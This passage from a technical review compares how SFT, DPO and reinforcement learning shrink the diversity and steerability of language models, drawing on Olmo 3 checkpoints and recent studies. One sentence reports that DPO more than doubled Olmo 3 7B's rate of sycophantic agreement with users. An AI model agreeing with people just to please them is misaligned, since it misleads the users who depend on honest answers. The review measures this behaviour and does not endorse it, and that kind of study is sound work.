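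The β in DPO is also hard to compare across recipes unless developers state the exact loss. *WildTrace* (2026), which retrained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, set β to 5, fifty times the 0.1 used in many of the experiments above. Some versions of DPO divide each log-ratio by the length of the response. In such a version, a β of 5 on a 500-token response gives the total log-ratio the same weight as a β of 0.01 in standard DPO. For GRPO, the retraining used groups of eight and clipping limits of 0.2 below and 0.272 above, close to DAPO's. These are the retraining team's settings and may differ from AI2's.

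### What the ablations found

When AI2 trained Olmo 3's Think model further with SFT on the chosen responses alone, the model's score fell on every evaluation task, whereas DPO on the chosen and rejected pairs improved it (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Pan and colleagues had found SFT on chosen responses almost as good as DPO. The results probably differ because of the starting point. Olmo's SFT model had already learned from strong reasoning models, so it may have had little to gain from imitating Qwen3-32B's answers, while the contrast between those answers and a much weaker model's still provided a useful training signal.

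In a second ablation, AI2 ran 1,000 steps of online training from the SFT model and, separately, from the DPO model. Starting from the DPO model gave better results overall, but starting from the SFT model did nearly as well on some tasks that online training targets, such as the 2025 AIME. AI2 filtered the training prompts separately for each starting model, so the two runs also differed in their data.

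DPO on these pairs also more than doubled Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a user for the sake of agreeing), and the rate stayed high through online training. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the delta-learning pairs. Both runs applied DPO to the same SFT model, so the difference comes from the data.

### Thirteen checkpoints

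Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three each from Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero variants with different rewards or training lengths. The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from each checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6. For the Think checkpoints, they removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

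The table shows changes in semantic diversity (the average distance between the embeddings of two responses) as percentages of the base model's diversity. Each figure is an average over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Online RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, which converts the distances into an effective number of different responses, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, out of a possible 16.

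The −38 in the table for Instruct's SFT stage is the net effect of two rounds of SFT. The first round, which produced the Think model that Instruct started from, cut diversity to 38% of the base level, and the second raised it to 62%.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and PRISM contains questions on which people disagree. CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict the output of short programs, HumanEval whether it can write working code, and IFEval whether it follows formatting instructions.

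| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| CRUXEval | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| HumanEval | −73 | −7 | +9 | −73 | −4 | 0 |
| IFEval | −45 | −7 | +9 | −51 | −5 | 0 |
| PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss of diversity to its SFT data, which came from two related teachers that write in similar ways. The rise in diversity when Instruct's SFT moved to broader data supports this. However, Instruct lost more diversity than Think at SFT on IFEval and on WildBench, a set of real user requests, and the two lines ended with the same 22% on PRISM. Broader data seems to have delayed the loss more than prevented it, and the researchers similarly conclude that data composition affects when diversity falls but perhaps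 not how far.

They attribute the small effect of DPO on Think partly to the model having little diversity left to lose, which is plausible. They add that a collapsed model assigns about the same probability to the chosen and rejected responses, so DPO's gradients are small. That would make sense for pairs sampled from the model itself, but two Qwen models of very different sizes generated most of these responses.

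Diversity rose during Think's online stage. The proposed explanation is that training without a KL penalty lets the policy recover answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. The missing penalty alone cannot explain the rise, because Instruct and RL-Zero also trained without one and both lost diversity. A penalty would probably have made recovery harder, because the usual reference for this stage would be the DPO model, which had only 34% of the base model's diversity.

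### Why RL-Zero kept so much

The retained share of 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning from a base model does little harm to diversity. Most RL-Zero variants improved little on these tasks, and a model that has barely changed will keep its diversity whatever the training method. On GSM8K, these variants solved 50% to 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as it would if nothing had changed.

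Among the variants that improved, diversity rose in one and fell in another. The variant with rewards for following instructions improved its IFEval accuracy from 45% to 60%, and the diversity of its correct responses rose from 0.333 to 0.371. Reinforcement learning produced its largest gain in the longer code run, which solved 67% of HumanEval problems, against 18% for the base model in the same comparison. The diversity of its correct solutions, measured with embeddings designed for code, fell from 0.168 to 0.124, almost the same as the 0.126 for Think, which went through the full pipeline.

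Karouzos and colleagues also argue that more specific rewards reduce diversity more, because the instruction-following variant retained 99% of the base level and the shorter code variant retained 88%. The 99% figure depends heavily on CRUXEval, where the instruction-following variant's diversity doubled. Without that task, the averages from the published table are about 93% and 89%. With only one training run per reward, a four-point gap is weak evidence for a general rule.

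### Lost errors and lost variety

When a model stops giving wrong answers, its responses become more alike, but this loss of diversity is desirable. To separate it from a harmful loss, Karouzos and colleagues compute diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, first over all responses and then over only the correct ones.

Suppose a base model answers the prime-number prompt with 23 in 25% of cases, 29 in 25% and 27, which is wrong, in 50%. Two responses count as different if they give different numbers. Two random responses then differ 62.5% of the time, and two random correct responses differ 50% of the time. If training removes 27 and leaves 23 and 29 equally likely, overall diversity falls to 50% and diversity among correct responses stays at 50%, so the whole fall comes from removing errors. If training leaves only 23, both fall to zero. Overall diversity then drops by 62.5 points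 and diversity among correct responses by 50, so 80% of the fall is a narrowing of correct answers.

The same calculation works for the released models. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model, and the last column divides the fall in diversity among correct responses by the fall among all responses.

| Task | All responses: base | All responses: Instruct | Correct responses: base | Correct responses: Instruct | Share from correct answers |
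|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues state shares in their text of 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The large gap on MBPP suggests that they averaged over models or prompts differently. In both sets of figures, most of the diversity lost on HumanEval was among incorrect answers, and most of the diversity lost on IFEval was among acceptable responses.

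The method probably understates the narrowing on hard tasks. It can compare correct responses only when a model gives at least two to the same prompt. The base model manages this mainly on easy prompts, where correct answers may be similar anyway, while Instruct manages it on many harder ones. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts that both models answer correctly at least twice.

Variety among correct responses is useful when a developer samples many answers and keeps the most common one. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve. Algebra problems give a more informative comparison, because one RL-Zero model and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% of them at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among correct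 answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think version gained 7.

### Reasoning and temperature

Think's reasoning might make its final answers similar, since a long derivation can leave only one natural conclusion. The researchers tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so the model answered immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the collapse is in the weights.

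Their table does not fully support this conclusion. On Reddit summaries, removing the reasoning raised the final Think model's diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, it raised diversity from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with the base model's 0.279. The summaries also became much worse. The judge preferred the news summaries to human-written references 50% of the time, down from 98%, so much of the regained diversity may be poor text. On most other tasks diversity changed little or fell, which is consistent with the conclusion.

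Sampling temperature is a bigger uncertainty. A temperature of 0.6 raises each token's probability to the power of 1/0.6 and rescales the results, which favours likely tokens. At the base model's recommended settings, a temperature of 1.0 and a stricter cut-off for unlikely tokens, its semantic diversity averaged 0.368 instead of 0.323. Karouzos and colleagues consider this difference small compared with the 62% loss at SFT.

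However, they ran this check only on the base model, and a low temperature can reduce a trained model's diversity far more. For example, at a temperature of 1, the base model might choose evenly between two answers while the trained model splits 90% to 10%. Two samples would then differ 50% of the time for the base model and 18% for the trained model, which therefore retains 36% of the base model's diversity. At 0.6, the base model's split stays even, but the trained model's becomes 97.5% to 2.5%. Its samples differ only 5% of the time, so it retains 10% of the diversity. Part of the measured collapse could therefore disappear at a higher temperature, and only tests of the trained models would show how much.

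Some test material also overlaps with the training data, and a model that has memorised a solution will repeat it. Matching 13-word sequences from the SFT data cover 22% of the HumanEval test text for Think and 30% for Instruct. The researchers found similar patterns on the nine tasks with an overlap of at most 2%, so memorisation does not explain the overall result.

### Default answers and steerability

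A model's narrow range of usual answers is less of a problem if users can still get other answers by asking. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) studies default collapse and steerability separately. Default collapse means that a model nearly always answers from one perspective when the prompt does not specify one. Steerability is the model's ability to take another perspective when told to.

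The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and compared training methods applied in separate runs, not successive stages of one recipe. The data are 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as whether to fix a travel itinerary in advance or leave it open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, and the researchers trained one model towards each side of each dimension, for 12 runs per setting. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows instructions to answer from each side.

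SFT had the clearest effect. With Llama-3.1, the trained side became the default on all unseen questions, and steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. In a related test, the model had to choose the answer that matched a described perspective. Its success rate fell from 76% to 11%, so it usually could no longer identify which answer the instruction called for. Results were nearly the same on work and family questions, two topics absent from the training data.

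These figures overstate the loss in ordinary use. When the models wrote answers in their own words, a judge rated how well they followed the instruction on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. For instructions to argue against the trained side, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the trained models still argued for the instructed side on average, though less clearly.

When GPT-4.1 mini was trained with DPO, a stronger tie to the starting model preserved its ability to answer differently on request (steerability) but not a balanced default. Default collapse was nearly complete at every setting. Steerability stayed above 80% with a β of 2, the stronger tie, and fell below 25% with a β of 0.05. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.)

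With reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1, the penalty behaved less predictably.

| β | Trained side is the default | Probability on the two answer letters | Steerability in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 91–95% | 6.28 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 13% | 4.31 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 20% | 4.56 |
| 0.001 | 92% | 41% | 5.38 |

In multiple choice, steerability fell faster with a weaker penalty, as the researchers expected, but in free text the models with the weakest penalty ended up the most steerable. The third column suggests that the training code was the cause. To avoid sampling, the code compared only the two answer options and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. The reward and the KL penalty then depended on the balance between the options, and neither stopped probability from moving to other text, so a model could satisfy a strong penalty and still drift far from its reference.

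The reward models also turned a majority into near-unanimity. When 75% of the training labels favoured one side, the reward model scored that side higher on most questions, and training at a β of 0.001 made it the default on 93% of questions, the same share as with unanimous labels. With a 55% majority, the share was 70%. This is the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues derived, made worse because the reward model had already exaggerated the majority.

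A short round of SFT on questions about which answer matches which perspective restored steerability to 95%, while the model still took the trained side by default on 90% of questions. The SFT questions are worded like the steering instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task. Better recognition of perspectives does not always come with a better ability to adopt them. In a replication on political survey questions, training towards one group's views raised recognition from 13% to 33%, but steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

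Dierking and colleagues also propose a second penalty that controls the default directly. Let q be the mix of perspectives that the developer wants, p the mix that the policy produces, and κ the strength of the new penalty. They subtract κ KL(p ‖ q) from the usual objective. The best mix is then proportional to

p_RL^(β/(β+κ)) × q^(κ/(β+κ))

where p_RL is the mix at the ordinary optimum. If p_RL is 99 to 1, q is even and κ equals β, the result is about 91 to 9. Within each perspective, the responses keep the proportions of the ordinary optimum. As β shrinks towards zero with an even q, the ratio between two perspectives approaches the exponential of their reward gap divided by κ. For a gap of 0.1, this is 2.7 to 1 with κ = 0.1 but 22,000 to 1 with κ = 0.01, so a weak second penalty protects a minority view no better than a weak KL penalty does.

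In practice, the method estimates p from all relevant prompts together. A model could therefore meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, even though it would never give a different view when asked the same question again. The researchers argue that the pooled target is closer to what matters in deployment. In preliminary tests in two settings, the method moved the mix of views towards the target while raising the reward on another dimension.

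### Separating the method from the recipe

The runs within each comparison in the controlled study share a starting model and differ in one chosen setting, so changes can be attributed to training. However, the study has a single run per configuration and trains on narrow, one-sided data, so its percentages do not predict what a mixed recipe would do. Released checkpoints show what a realistic recipe produced, but the loss, the data, the learning rate and the starting model all change between stages, so a difference between two stages cannot be attributed to any one of them.

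The Olmo 3 results don't show how much diversity DPO would remove from a fresh base model, because both the Think and Instruct lines went through SFT first. DPO removed 4% of the diversity in one line and 23% in the other, but the lines used different SFT models and different preference pairs, and either could explain the gap. RL-Zero is also hard to compare with Think because it skipped two earlier stages and reached much lower accuracy. All 13 checkpoints descend from one base model, so the results don't show whether another model family would lose diversity at the same stages.

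An experiment could separate these factors by training four copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same prompts: one with SFT on the chosen responses, one with DPO on the preference pairs, and two with online reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty. The comparison would need several seeds and temperatures, and checkpoints of equal quality. AI2's ablation already compares SFT on the chosen responses with DPO by benchmark score. Drawing 16 responses per prompt from those models would show which method narrows the answers more.
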